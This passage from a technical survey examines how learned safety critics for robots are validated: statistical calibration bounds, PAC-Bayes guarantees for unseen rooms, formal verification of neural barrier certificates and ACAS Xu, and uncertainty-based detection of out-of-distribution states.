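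The argument holds even for a poor critic. If the critic's scores were random numbers, the filter would still miss only 5% of hazards, but it would also reject about 95% of safe actions. Mootz and colleagues measured how often a filter rejects safe actions for the ball in the maze. When the filter used the world model's latent, it rejected 4% of safe actions at a target of 20% missed hazards, 30% at a target of 2%, and 67% at a target of 0.2%. A different latent more than halved the last figure.

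Stricter targets also require more hazards. The calculation must give a rank of at least 1, meaning the lowest score, so a 5% target requires at least 19 hazards and a 0.1% target requires at least 999.

The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the team might have drawn. For one particular set of 199, the miss rate will lie between roughly 3% and 8% about nine times in ten. A team that wants 95% confidence that its own threshold misses at most 5% should use the fifth-lowest score instead of the tenth. The binomial condition gives the same answer, with $N$ = 199, $\varepsilon$ = 5% and at most four misses.

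The results agree because this form of conformal prediction reduces to the sample-based method, as Lin and Bansal prove. Their three-car sample gives a safe fraction of 99.980% for a guarantee that holds on average, 99.979% with 90% confidence and 99.974% with $\beta = 10^{-16}$. The difference is negligible with millions of samples but matters with 20 clean runs, where the average guarantee gives a failure rate of 1 in 21, or 4.8%, compared with the 14% limit at 95% confidence.

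### When the new hazards are different

The ranking argument depends on exchangeability, which means that swapping calibration cases with new cases would not change their joint probability. Independent draws from the same situations are exchangeable, but nearly identical frames of one accident are not, so Mootz and colleagues took only one hazard from each of 598 recorded episodes.

A change in the mix of hazards is enough to break the bound. Suppose the filter misses 5% of familiar hazards, but 20% of the hazards in a new building are of a kind that it misses half the time. The real miss rate is then

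$$0.8 \times 5\% + 0.2 \times 50\% = 14\%$$

which is nearly three times the target. Missing half of an unfamiliar kind is quite plausible. When Shan and colleagues removed gradual slips from the Safe-Guard critic's training data, it missed 56% of them.

Mootz and colleagues found a similar weakness without any shift. One of their filters had a 2% target and missed 1.8% of all hazards, but it missed 15.3% of those caused by the movable block, which its latent representation barely encoded. The bound held overall because block hazards were rare. They made up at most about 12% of the total, if the two rates are comparable. In a maze where the block caused half of all hazards, the same filter would miss at least 7.7%. A team can set a separate threshold for each known kind of hazard, but each threshold needs its own calibration examples, and this approach doesn't cover hazards that nobody anticipated.

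The filter can also break exchangeability, because it changes what the robot does. *When World Models Lie* notes that its guarantee can fail if the calibration runs contain no recovery actions. Recording the calibration runs with the filter on helps, but the new threshold will change the robot's behaviour again. The bound that Mootz and colleagues prove has a related gap, because their calibration hazards came from random actions but the filter has to judge a planner's proposals. Some newer methods keep adjusting the threshold during use.

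The 5% applies to each hazard, and a run may contain several. A team that wants it to apply to each run can record the lowest score that any hazard received in each run and rank those scores instead.

### Bounds for unseen environments

A household robot has to work in rooms its makers have never seen, so the room is the natural unit for a bound. Once training is finished, the team can test the robot in new, randomly chosen rooms and use the methods above. PAC-Bayes ("probably approximately correct") bounds instead let a team use the same rooms for training and for the guarantee, by subtracting a penalty for how much the robot has adapted to them.

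*Sim-to-Lab-to-Real* (Hsu, Ren and colleagues, 2023) applied this to a robot that crosses a furnished room using a camera. A reachability critic decides when a fallback policy takes over from the task policy. The task policy also receives a list of random numbers, drawn once per run, that vary its behaviour, such as which way it goes round a table. The team first trained the policies in varied simulated rooms, then froze the networks and adjusted only the distribution of the random numbers, using a second set of $N$ rooms.

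Let $P_0$ be the distribution before this adjustment and $P$ the one after it. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of rooms,

$$R_{\text{new}}(P) \ge R_{\text{train}}(P) - \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,P_0) + \ln(2\sqrt{N}/\delta)}{2N}}$$

Here $R_{\text{train}}$ is the average success or safety rate in the second set of rooms, $R_{\text{new}}$ is the expected rate in new rooms from the same source, and $\mathrm{KL}$ measures how far $P$ has moved from $P_0$. The penalty is larger for a robot that has adapted heavily to its training rooms.

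The penalty is substantial even if the distribution has not moved at all. At the 99% confidence that Hsu and colleagues used, it is 19.5 percentage points for 100 rooms, 6.6 for 1,000 and 2.2 for 10,000. They computed their final bounds with a slightly tighter version of the formula and then measured how often the robot avoided collisions in new simulated rooms:

| Rooms | Number in second set | Guaranteed safe | Measured safe |
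|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 100 | 79.3% | 95.4% |
| Simple | 1,000 | 91.1% | 95.4% |
| Densely furnished | 100 | 41.2% | 58.3% |
| Densely furnished | 1,000 | 63.0% | 70.9% |
| Realistic layouts | 1,000 | 70.8% | 79.4% |

Every bound held. In the simple rooms, adding training rooms did not change the measured safety but brought the guaranteed safety much closer to it.

The guarantees are weak by the standards of a safety case, since 70.8% allows a collision in more than a quarter of new rooms. They are also bounds on the behaviour of the whole robot, so they don't reveal how often the critic was wrong. But they do show that the filter helped. Without it, the guarantee for the realistic rooms was 30.4% and the measured safety was 36.7%. (The paper's text describes the bound as improving from 0.367 to 0.794, but according to its own table these are the measured rates.)

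A separate test set would give a tighter guarantee. If the robot were safe in 79.4% of cases across 1,000 further rooms, a standard bound would guarantee a safety rate of about 74.6% at the same confidence. Testing in that many extra rooms is trivial in a simple simulation but impractical in the real world.

Hsu and colleagues also tested a four-legged robot in ten real rooms, three times in each. It avoided collisions in 26 of 30 runs (86.7%) and reached its target in 23 (76.7%), compared with guarantees of 70.8% and 70.1%. They take this as validation, but 30 runs are too few to rule out a true success rate below the guaranteed 70.1%. Even if the runs were independent, 23 successes would be compatible with a rate as low as 61%, and three runs in the same room are probably not independent.

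The guarantee doesn't strictly cover those rooms, because the theorem assumes that the real rooms come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. The "Lab" in the title was a simulator with realistic furniture. The real rooms were chosen to resemble the simulated ones in layout and difficulty, which makes a large shift less likely, but they weren't drawn at random. Hsu and colleagues acknowledge the assumption and argue that a certificate is still useful if the shift is slight.

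### Where the remaining errors can be

All of these methods can rule out a high average error rate in the situations that supplied the samples, but the critic could still be wrong nearly all the time in a small region.

Suppose a critic for the toy car is perfect except that it misses every unsafe state in a ten-degree band of headings. About 22% of all states are unsafe, so these misses make up 0.8% of the states that the critic calls safe. A test with a million random samples would almost certainly certify that at most 1% of the states it calls safe are unsafe, even though the critic would give no protection to a car travelling along a street in that direction.

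Liu, Tabbara and colleagues (2026), in *On the Limits of Sampling-Based Reachability*, study how many samples it would take to close this kind of gap in a slightly different problem. They use the end points of random runs to reconstruct the set of states that a system can reach. An estimate can cover 99.9% of the probability and still miss a thin region far from the rest, so they require every point of the true set to be within a distance $r$ of the estimated set, and vice versa.

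For the hardest cases they consider, any method based on independent random samples needs at least

$$\frac{1}{2^{n+1}}\left(\frac{e^{LT}R}{r}\right)^{n}\ln\frac{1}{2\delta}$$

of them, where $n$ is the number of state variables, $R$ is the radius of a ball with the same volume as the set of starting states, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk of failure. The factor $e^{LT}$ limits how much the motion can stretch the distance between neighbouring states in the time $T$. With no stretching, an accuracy of one twentieth of $R$ and a 5% risk, the formula gives about 1,150 samples for three variables and 1.15 billion for nine. If the motion can double distances, nine variables need another 512 times as many.

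This is a worst-case result, and it does not apply to searches that use earlier samples to choose later ones. In experiments with a simulated robot arm, such a search needed fewer samples, but the number still grew with dimension.

A more practical response is to sample where the robot will be. Smith and colleagues first certify a cautious region for the whole state space. When the drone leaves that region, they draw new samples from a ball around the nearest point on its edge, and if none of the simulated runs fails, they let the learned policy continue inside the ball. This concentrates the evidence on the states that matter at that moment, but its usefulness still depends on how the samples are distributed. If such a ball spans all twelve of the drone's state variables, only about one uniform sample in 4,096 falls within half a radius of the centre. A local certificate could therefore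 be correct on average over the ball and still provide very little evidence about the states near its centre.

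## Proving properties of a learned critic

A million random samples can miss a critic's worst errors if they occupy a small enough part of the state space, such as a ten-degree band of headings. A proof covers every state in a stated domain. But some published guarantees for safety critics assume that the critic is accurate. Other proofs are about the actual weights of a trained network and can rule out errors that no practical test would find, but the examples below are small systems with known equations.

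### Guarantees that assume an accurate critic

Srinivasan and colleagues prove that a robot learning a new task under their filter uses only policies whose discounted failure probability stays below the threshold. They make four assumptions for the proof, and they note that they do not make them in their experiments:

- For every state and action the robot has experienced, the critic's score is correct.
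- If an action can lead directly to a failure state, it does so with a probability above the threshold.
- The training data cover every state and action that the robot meets in the new task.
- From every state that is not itself a failure, some action can lead to another state that is not a failure.

A proof that assumes accuracy and coverage does not show that the critic generalises. The assumption about probabilities also excludes actions with a small risk of immediate failure, such as a 5% chance when the threshold is 0.1. In one of the test environments, a simulated agent can cross a narrow bridge between two lava pits while random noise disturbs its movements, and a step near the edge probably carries such a risk.

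The last assumption fails for the toy car. When the car is two centimetres from the obstacle and pointing at its centre, all three steering commands take it into the obstacle. If the assumption held in a system without randomness, a robot that had not yet failed could always avoid failure. The unsafe set would then be no larger than the failure set, and a filter would need to check only one step ahead.

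The theorem also bounds the discounted probability of a crash, not the true probability, so even a crash that is sure to happen can stay within the limit if it is far enough in the future.

The theorem shows that the filter's rule is sound if the critic is right. If a robot exceeds the bound, at least one assumption must be false. Experiments are needed to show how well the method works when the assumptions hold only roughly. In the paper's experiments, a simulated four-legged robot fell about 5% of the time while learning to walk faster, roughly a third as often as without the critic.

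*Safe Score Matching* assumes a limit on the critic's error instead of perfect accuracy. The method trains a policy to pursue its task where the critic's value indicates safety and to reduce the danger elsewhere. Suppose the critic's value is never off by more than $\varepsilon$ for any state and action it has to judge. If positive values mean safe, an action with a predicted value of at least $\varepsilon$ is truly safe, because

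$$Q_{\text{true}} \ge Q_{\text{predicted}} - \varepsilon \ge 0$$

If a critic's predicted clearances are never wrong by more than 10 cm, for example, the filter can require a predicted clearance of at least 10 cm.

The paper's experiments leave this margin at zero. The critic can then wrongly accept an action only if the action's true value lies between $-\varepsilon$ and 0. This is reassuring only if $\varepsilon$ is small, and nobody knows how large it is. The paper states that it assumes the bound without establishing it, and it calls learning an accurate critic from constantly changing data an open problem. A low average error on test data doesn't establish the bound, because a large error at a single state would violate it. The largest error in a test sample gives only a lower limit on $\varepsilon$.

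Another result in the paper has a similar weakness. The method estimates the best value achievable from a state by trying a limited number of actions. If it misses the best one, the state looks more dangerous than a fixed critic's own scores imply. During training, however, the estimate also feeds into the critic's targets, and according to the paper, errors in the learned critic can then make the result too cautious or not cautious enough.

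### The three conditions of a barrier certificate

To prove something about a trained network without assuming that it is accurate, researchers can check whether it is a barrier certificate. Ren, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Verification and Falsification of ReLU Neural Barrier Certificates*, define this as a continuous function $h$ of the state that meets three conditions:

1. $h$ is non-negative at every starting state.
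2. $h$ is negative at every failure state.
3. A system that enters the region where $h \ge 0$ never leaves it.

Together, these conditions guarantee that the system never fails from any of the starting states. A reachability critic is a natural candidate for $h$ because its value should be non-negative exactly where the robot can stay safe. If the filter uses a nonzero threshold, $h$ is the critic's value minus that threshold.

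For motion in continuous time, a proof of the third condition only has to check the boundary, where $h = 0$, rather than every future path. The system has to cross the boundary to leave the region, so it is enough to show that the motion at each boundary point is inwards or along the boundary. The critic's values deep inside the region can be badly wrong without affecting the result.

If a critic is proven to meet the certificate conditions, every state it classifies as safe is safe for the modelled system, so its false-safe rate on that system is zero. But the conditions do not limit its false-unsafe rate. The critic may classify little more than the starting states as safe, and classify as unsafe a large region where the robot would be safe.

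### A certificate worked by hand

Suppose a drone flies along the middle of a corridor, and $x$ is its sideways distance from the centre line in metres. The controller moves the drone back towards the centre at a speed equal to that distance, so $x' = -x$, where $x'$ is the sideways velocity. The drone starts within half a metre of the centre, and the walls are 1.5 m away on each side. The candidate certificate is

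$$h(x) = 1 - |x|$$

At the starting states, $h$ is at least 0.5. At the walls it is −0.5, so the first two conditions hold. The boundary consists of two points, $x = -1$ and $x = 1$. At each one, the rate of change of $h$ is its slope multiplied by the drone's velocity:

| | $x = -1$ | $x = 1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Slope of $h$ | 1 | −1 |
| Velocity in still air | 1 | −1 |
| Rate of change of $h$ in still air | 1 | 1 |
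| Velocity with a crosswind of 1.2 m/s | 2.2 | 0.2 |
| Rate of change of $h$ with the crosswind | 2.2 | −0.2 |

In still air, $h$ increases at both points, so the drone can't leave the region and the certificate is valid. With a steady crosswind that the model left out, the true dynamics are $x' = -x + 1.2$. At $x = 1$ the wind is stronger than the controller's correction, so $h$ decreases and the certificate fails. The original proof remains correct, but only for the drone in still air.

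Although the certificate fails in this wind, the drone doesn't crash. It settles at $x = 1.2$, 30 cm from the wall. A wider certificate, $h(x) = 1.3 - |x|$, would prove that it is safe, because at $x = 1.3$ the drone moves back towards the centre at 0.1 m/s. But in a narrower corridor with walls at 1.1 m, the same wind would push a drone that starts at $x = 0.5$ into the wall after 1.9 seconds. The original certificate is valid in still air in both corridors, so that result doesn't show which corridor is safe in the wind.

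A team can make the proof more robust by including a range of winds. With a wind of speed $w$ blowing towards $x = 1$, $h$ changes there at the rate $1 - w$. The original certificate therefore holds for every wind up to 1 m/s in either direction, even if the wind keeps changing. The proof still depends on an estimate of the strongest wind, but people can measure and argue about that number.

### Checking a network region by region

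The function $1 - |x|$ can also be written as a tiny neural network. A ReLU neuron outputs the weighted sum of its inputs if that sum is positive, and zero otherwise. Two such neurons are enough, because $|x| = \max(0, x) + \max(0, -x)$. One is active for positive $x$ and the other for negative $x$, so the network's output is a straight line on each side of zero.

Larger ReLU networks follow the same pattern. As long as the same neurons stay on, the output is a linear function of the input, $h(x) = w \cdot x + b$. The network therefore divides the state space into regions with flat sides, each with its own slope $w$. If the system moves according to $x' = f(x)$, the third condition becomes

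$$w \cdot f(x) \ge 0$$

for every boundary point in each region. A network with two layers of 64 neurons has up to $2^{128}$ on-off patterns, or about $3 \times 10^{38}$, but only regions that contain part of the boundary matter. In one such network for a three-dimensional problem, there were 6,545 of them.

That count comes from *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions* (Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues, 2023). The paper studies control barrier functions, for which the controller is not fixed in advance. The proof has to show that, at every boundary point, some permitted action keeps the system in the region, and the filter then has to choose such an action.

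This freedom makes the corners between regions important. In their example, the state has two variables, the region is a diamond given by $h = 1 - |x_1| - |x_2|$, and the control $u$ can take any value:

$$x_1' = x_1 + u, \qquad x_2' = -x_1 + 5x_2$$

At every point on an edge of the diamond, except at the corners, some value of $u$ keeps $h$ from falling. At the top corner, where $x_1 = 0$ and $x_2 = 1$, the right edge requires $u \le -5$ and the left edge requires $u \ge 5$, so no control can satisfy both. The state moves upwards at a speed of 5 whatever $u$ is, so it leaves the diamond. A test at random boundary points would almost certainly miss this failure because a corner has no length. A proof that ignored corners would also miss it.

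To find the relevant regions, Zhang and colleagues divide the state space into small cubes and calculate limits on the network's output in each one. They discard the cubes where the output can't be zero and list the possible on-off patterns in the rest. Then they check each region and each place where regions meet. One of their systems is a drone that flies at constant speed and steers around a tree trunk, much like the toy car. For the network with 6,545 regions, the whole process took 3 hours and 16 minutes, including 18 seconds for the final check. For a spacecraft with six state variables, a network with three layers of 32 neurons had 207,405 regions and took 3 hours and 52 minutes.

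Whether a certificate for the drone holds also depends on the controller. A general-purpose solver rejected one certificate when the check used the drone's original controller. At the state where the check failed, $h$ was 0.0033, almost on the boundary. The original controller made $h$ fall at a rate of 1.30, but without any steering $h$ would have risen slightly. Zhang and colleagues accept this certificate because a filter can replace the original action. Their proof therefore applies to the drone with the filter. Without the filter, the drone may well leave the region.

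Such a proof should also include the limits of the motors or steering. Zhang and colleagues' method can include them, but leaving them out makes the check much easier. For many systems with unlimited control, a region passes automatically if the control has any effect on $h$ there. If the toy car could turn on the spot, it would never be trapped in front of the obstacle, so a proof based on that assumption would be of little use for the real car.

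### Making the networks easier to check

In *SEEV*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2024) reduce the work in two ways. During training, they penalise the network if different neurons are on at nearby boundary points, which leads to fewer and larger regions. During verification, they start from one boundary region and switch one neuron at a time to find its neighbours, so they don't need the cubes. They try simple tests first and use the slower calculation only if those fail. When they find a state that breaks a condition, they add it to the training data.

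For a spacecraft network with four layers of 8 neurons, the strongest training penalty cut the number of boundary regions from 6,371 to 627 without reducing the share of the safe region that the certificate covered. But for one small drone network, the penalty reduced coverage from 91.9% to about 86%.

*SEEV* compares its verification times with those of the 2023 method and dReal, a general-purpose solver:

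| System | State variables | Network | dReal | 2023 method | SEEV |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux, a standard test problem | 2 | 2 layers of 512 | over 3 h | 631 s | 3.3 s |
| Drone and tree | 3 | 1 layer of 128 | over 3 h | 207 s | 20.6 s |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 4 layers of 8 | not usable | 299 s | 60.1 s |
| High-order test system | 8 | 4 layers of 16 | over 3 h | over 3 h | 22.4 s |

The number of neurons alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to check. The Darboux network has 1,024 neurons but only 15 boundary regions, which is probably why it was so quick to check. A network of the same size in the 2023 paper has 1,150 boundary regions. The network for the eight-dimensional system has far fewer neurons but 3,984 boundary regions. The paper lists as remaining difficulties larger systems and networks that don't use ReLU neurons and so have no flat-sided regions.

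### Disproving a certificate

If a verifier fails to find a proof, the certificate may be wrong or the verifier may be too weak. Ren and colleagues present a method that can often distinguish these cases. They consider a system with its controller built in, so the motion at each state is fixed, and prove that the certificate satisfies the third condition if and only if every boundary region passes the slope test, including at its edges.

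Corners then need no separate check. If the motion at a corner crosses one of the neighbouring faces outwards, it also does so just beside the corner, because the motion changes gradually from point to point. In the diamond example, any fixed, continuous controller would violate the condition on at least one of the two edges near the top corner. If ten regions meet at a point, this means checking at most ten regions instead of 1,023 combinations of them.

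The 2023 method handles the inside of each region separately from the corners, but standard solvers can't exclude a region's edges from a calculation. Ren and colleagues argue that a failure in that method's calculation therefore didn't establish whether there was a real violation. Their theorem also shows that, for a system with a fixed controller, such a failure is a real violation.

The method finds a first boundary region by choosing a point in the starting set and one in the failure set and repeatedly halving the line between them. It then spreads to neighbouring regions until it has covered the whole connected boundary. In each region, an optimiser searches for the boundary point with the lowest value of $w \cdot f(x)$. A single negative value disproves the certificate. For nonlinear systems, the optimiser can miss the lowest point, so if it finds no negative value, dReal then tries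 to prove that none exists. The method checks the starting states and failure states in a similar way.

They tested 24 networks, proving 17 certificates and disproving 7. The 2023 method could prove only five of them, all for the two-dimensional system. These are some of the larger cases, together with the smallest for comparison:

| State variables | Network | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 layer of 32 | proved | 3.9 |
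| 2 | 2 layers of 96 | disproved | 774 |
| 3 | 2 layers of 96 | proved | 19,686 |
| 4 | 2 layers of 24 | disproved | 22,571 |
| 6 | 1 layer of 20 | proved | 19,842 |
| 6 | 2 layers of 12 | disproved | 31,113 |

The results table gives no unit for the times. If they are in seconds, as in the two earlier papers, the slowest check, on a network with 24 neurons, took more than eight and a half hours. Ren and colleagues' method was faster than the 2023 method in all but one of the cases that both completed. Its times are not directly comparable with SEEV's, because the systems differ and SEEV trains its networks to be easy to check.

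The seven disproved certificates are a good argument for this kind of verification, because a network can satisfy the conditions at all its training points and still break them between those points. However, a disproof doesn't establish how large the faulty area is, and the system itself may still be safe, as with the drone in the crosswind.

All these systems have far fewer variables than many robot critics take as input. The largest has eight state variables, whereas the latent for the arm with the bag of sweets has 98,304 numbers. The methods also need equations for the system's motion, which nobody has for the sweets.

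### Correct outputs and colliding aircraft

Proving facts about a network's individual outputs is much easier than proving how a vehicle will behave under the network's control. The best-known example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. It uses a large table that scores each possible turn command in each situation, much like a safety critic. Because the table needs a lot of storage, engineers trained neural networks to approximate it. Manzanas Lopez, Johnson and colleagues write in *Neural Network Verification Methods for Closed-Loop ACAS Xu Properties* that nobody can certify such approximations for aircraft without exhaustively verifying that they are safe.

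*Reluplex* (2017) introduced a solver that could prove properties of the prototype ACAS Xu networks, which were about ten times larger than earlier methods could handle. A typical property is that if another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching, the network never reports that the way is clear. The solver looks for an input in the stated range that violates the property. If it can show that there is none, the property holds for the whole range.

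Checking every combination of on and off neurons would take far too long. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) explains that the solver instead lets a neuron's input and output be temporarily inconsistent and repairs inconsistencies as it goes. It considers a neuron's on and off cases separately only when necessary, which it often isn't. *Conv-Reluplex* presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, which are often used for images.

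But a rule about single outputs does not guarantee that the aircraft stay apart. Suppose someone proves that the toy car's controller always turns when the obstacle is less than a metre ahead. The controller could satisfy this rule at every step and still drive straight into the obstacle by alternating between left and right. Or the rule might require a turn only within 40 cm, when the car can no longer avoid the crash.

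*Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* (2022) analysed the networks together with the movement of the aircraft. The method rounds the network's inputs to a finite grid, so a computer can run the network on every rounded input. It then works backwards from collisions to find the situations that could lead to them. If it can't prove safety, it uses a finer grid until it either succeeds or finds a collision that also occurs without rounding. It found such collisions even assuming perfect sensors, aircraft that obey commands instantly and an intruder that flies in a straight line. Bak (2024), in *CAREER*, shows two of the unsafe encounters.

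In one encounter that the 2022 paper lists step by step, the system used four different networks over 12 consecutive steps, because the choice of network depends partly on the previous command. It ordered a weak right turn nine times and then a strong right turn three times, while the distance to the other aircraft fell from about 4,200 to 1,800 feet. Proving a property of one network at one step doesn't show whether that sequence of turns is enough to keep the aircraft safely apart.

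The collisions do not contradict the earlier proofs, which concern different statements. The collisions also involve an early prototype, so they are not evidence that the system in use is unsafe. Even a closed-loop proof for ACAS Xu would be specific to one aircraft model. *ACAS Xu Benchmarks* (Sheikhi and Bak, 2023) provides simulations of the same system with two models, one that turns as simply as the toy car and one of an F-16 fighter. A proof for the simple model wouldn't cover the F-16, which can't change its turning rate instantly.

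### Premises that the proof cannot check

Within its model and domain, a valid certificate rules out even rare exceptions. In still air, the drone in the corridor can't reach a wall from any starting point between −1 and 1. A sample-based certificate would still allow a small share of bad states. Anyone who relies on the proof still has to check by other means that the model matches the robot.

The software that produces the proof can introduce errors. Ren and colleagues point out that the 2023 method is correct only if its optimiser always finds the true optimum, which is hard to ensure for nonlinear systems. dReal avoids this problem by allowing for a set numerical error, but as a result its answer is sometimes inconclusive. The team also has to repeat the verification after retraining, because even a small change to the critic's weights moves the boundary.

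The barrier condition above also assumes that the controller reacts continuously, but a real controller acts at intervals. If the drone's controller measured its position only every 2.5 seconds and kept the same speed in between, it would carry the drone from $x = 1$ to $x = -1.5$, into the opposite wall. Real controllers are much faster, but even the toy car travels 5 cm between decisions. A proof for the real controller has to account for those intervals or keep an extra margin at the boundary.

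Using a world model as the dynamics doesn't solve the problem of unknown equations. A team could in principle prove a certificate for the world model, since it is a network with known weights. But the proof would apply only to the sweets as the model predicts them, so it couldn't rule out spills that the model fails to predict. A proof over latent states also needs a margin for whatever the encoder fails to capture.

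Errors in perception can be harder to notice than errors in the dynamics. Suppose there is no wind, but the drone's position sensor reads 1.2 m too low. The controller responds to $x - 1.2$ instead of $x$, so the drone moves according to $x' = -x + 1.2$, as it did in the crosswind. In the wind, a filter with a working sensor would calculate a value of $h$ below zero. With the faulty sensor, the drone settles 1.2 m from the centre, but the sensor reads zero, so the filter calculates the highest possible value of $h$. In the corridor with walls at 1.1 m, the drone would hit the wall without the filter detecting any danger.

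The failure set may also be wrong. The toy car counts as crashed only when its centre is inside the obstacle. If a real car were 20 cm wide, its side would hit the obstacle while its centre was still 10 cm outside, and a certificate for the original failure set could allow that. The team could fix this by enlarging the obstacle in the model and repeating the proof. A hazard that nobody has thought of, such as a cable across the corridor, is harder to address because the verifier checks only the failures that people have specified.

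## Detecting when the critic has left its training data

Every proof or error bound applies only to a stated model or population, and a robot can move outside both without any visible sign. The critic's score may not show this either, because a neural network returns a number for any input. Engineers therefore run detectors alongside the critic to estimate whether its scores are still reliable. Researchers call an input out-of-distribution if it is unlike the training data.

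### How a critic becomes confidently wrong

In one example from *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025), the toy car has to avoid a round obstacle and a rectangular area, but its world model's training data contain no examples of the car entering the rectangle. When the model predicts the result of actions that take the car into the rectangle, it shows the car entering and then jumping to a safe position. A critic trained on such predictions learns that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

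This happens because a world model learns to produce latents like those in its training data, none of which shows a car inside the rectangle. Each imagined scene therefore looks ordinary, and only the step from one to the next is impossible.

The critic's training target can make this worse, because it assumes the robot will take the best available action. Suppose a state offers ten unfamiliar actions, each with a true value of −0.1, and the world model's errors shift each value at random with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest of the ten estimates will be about +0.21 on average, so the critic classifies the state as safe and the fallback policy learns to choose the action whose value is most overestimated. *Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (2026) gives this as a reason to penalise unfamiliar transitions when training a safety filter.

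Gaps in the data can also make a critic too cautious, as in the experiment by Nakamura and colleagues with a world model trained on data with no right turns. Suppose the obstacle's centre is 90 cm ahead of the car and 30 cm to the left of its path. A hard right turn clears the obstacle by 12 cm, but a hard left turn runs into it. A critic trained only on left turns will classify this state as unsafe, even though the car can avoid the obstacle by turning right.

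The direction of the critic's error depends on what is missing from its training data. A missing escape route can only lower the best achievable value, while a missing hazard makes some futures look better than they are. Robot data often lack both, but missing hazards are the bigger worry because people who collect demonstrations try to avoid accidents.

### Measuring unfamiliarity

One kind of detector estimates density by fitting a probability model to the training data, and raises an alarm when a new input falls where the data are sparse. For a world model, the detector's input must include the action as well as the predicted latent. The car that jumped out of the rectangle ends up in an ordinary scene, so a detector given only the predicted latent raises no alarm.

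Another kind of detector uses an ensemble, a set of networks trained on the same task from different random starting weights. Their outputs tend to be similar where training data are plentiful and to differ where the data do not determine the answer, so the size of the difference serves as a measure of how unfamiliar an input is.

*Generalizing from a few environments in safety-critical reinforcement learning* (Kenton, Filos and colleagues, 2019) tested ensembles in two games. In the simpler one, an agent had to reach a goal on a five-by-five grid without stepping on a lava square. A standard agent still stepped on lava in new grids after training on 1,000 others. Averaging nine independently trained networks made this less frequent, and so did a separate classifier that blocked dangerous moves. With more than 100 training grids, however, the agent with the classifier solved fewer new grids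 than the standard agent, possibly because of false alarms.

In the harder game, CoinRun, the agent has to jump over lava. An ensemble of five agents fell in about as often as a single agent. Disagreement among the five agents helped predict a catastrophe one step ahead when they had trained on only ten levels, but it helped less for predictions ten steps ahead or after training on more levels. Kenton and colleagues suspect that the timing of the danger explains the difference between the games. An agent in mid-air can no longer avoid the lava, so a warning one step before it lands comes too late.

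Disagreement also has to be separated from randomness in the world itself. Suppose two networks predict how far a block will slide. If both predict 5 cm with a standard deviation of 2 cm, they agree that the outcome is random. If one predicts exactly 3 cm and the other exactly 7 cm, at least one of them is wrong. The total variance is 4 cm² in both cases, but it splits differently:

$$\text{total variance} = \text{average variance within networks} + \text{variance between their means}$$

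All the variance is within the networks in the first pair and between them in the second. More data would reduce the variance between networks, which reflects a lack of knowledge (epistemic uncertainty), but it would not make the block's sliding less random (aleatoric uncertainty). A detector that uses the total variance may keep raising alarms about events that are familiar but unpredictable.

Seo and colleagues use a version of this idea based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. Each of $K$ networks predicts a distribution $f_k$ over the next latent, and the uncertainty is

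$$u = H\!\left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_k f_k\right) - \frac{1}{K}\sum_k H(f_k)$$

where $H$ is the entropy. If all the networks predict the same distribution, $u$ is zero, however broad that distribution is.

Disagreement can also be measured between the critics themselves. Ju and colleagues use the spread among their five networks to control how strongly the filter intervenes. *Latent Q-Barrier Shielding for Safe In-Context Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses the highest cost that any critic in the ensemble predicts, and describes this as a heuristic. In *SEVI* (2026), a single network outputs both a risk and an estimate of its own uncertainty, and the recovery policy takes over if either is too high.

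This kind of pessimism works only if at least one critic detects the hazard. If five critics each miss 20% of hazards independently, only about one hazard in 3,000 is missed by all five. But if every miss comes from a gap in their shared training data, all five miss the same 20% of hazards, as a single critic would.

### Treating ignorance as a failure

The method of Seo and colleagues, called UNISafe, deals with the timing problem from CoinRun by adding unfamiliar transitions to the failure set. The safety margin becomes

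$$\tilde\ell = \min\{\ell,\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\}$$

where $\ell$ is the ordinary margin, $\epsilon$ is the uncertainty threshold and $\kappa$ is a positive constant. The new margin is negative if the world model predicts a failure or if its prediction is too uncertain. The critic then trains on the usual reachability target, which carries both kinds of failure backwards. It therefore learns to flag states from which the robot can no longer avoid unfamiliar territory, and the fallback policy learns to stay where the world model has data.

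The team sets the threshold by conformal calibration on held-out recordings. For the car, they used 500. For each recording, they found the level of uncertainty that only 5% of its steps exceeded, then took the 476th smallest of these 500 levels as the threshold. For a new recording from the same source, there is then at least a 95% chance that no more than 5% of its steps exceed the threshold.

This guarantee limits only false alarms on familiar data. Limiting missed alarms on unfamiliar data would require a representative sample of such data, which nobody has. A looser threshold, which raises fewer alarms, would also satisfy the guarantee.

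An experiment with the car shows how much this matters. The failure set consisted of two strips along the sides of a square area, and the training data were 1,000 recordings that never entered them. The critic had to infer the danger entirely from the lack of data. Seo and colleagues compared its labels with an exact grid solution. Their results count safe states as positive, so the true negative rate is the share of unsafe states that the critic caught. Converted to error rates, the results are:

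| Detector | False-safe rate | False-unsafe rate | Balanced accuracy | Runs kept safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble, lack of knowledge only | 5% | 7% | 0.94 | 97% |
| Same, threshold raised by 0.3 | 57% | 2% | 0.71 | not reported |
| Same, threshold lowered by 0.3 | 4% | 15% | 0.90 | not reported |
| Ensemble, without separating randomness | 3% | 12% | 0.93 | 94% |
| Largest predicted randomness | 12% | 22% | 0.83 | 79% |
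| Density of latent and action | 13% | 2% | 0.92 | 77% |
| Density of latent alone | 44% | 1% | 0.77 | 64% |

Raising the threshold cut the share of unsafe states the critic caught from 95% to 43%, even though the higher threshold would have passed the calibration test even more easily. The density detector that ignored the action missed 44% of unsafe states, as expected from the jumping car. Separating ignorance from randomness made little difference to balanced accuracy here, but Seo and colleagues note that this car moves with little randomness.

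The 5% false-safe rate also makes the critic look a little better than it is. The reported rates imply that about 53% of the tested states were unsafe, and the two strips where the car has already failed cover 40% of the square. If the test states covered the square evenly, the car had already failed in about three quarters of the unsafe states. In the rest, it had not yet failed but could no longer avoid failing. If all the misses were in this second group, the critic missed about a fifth of it.

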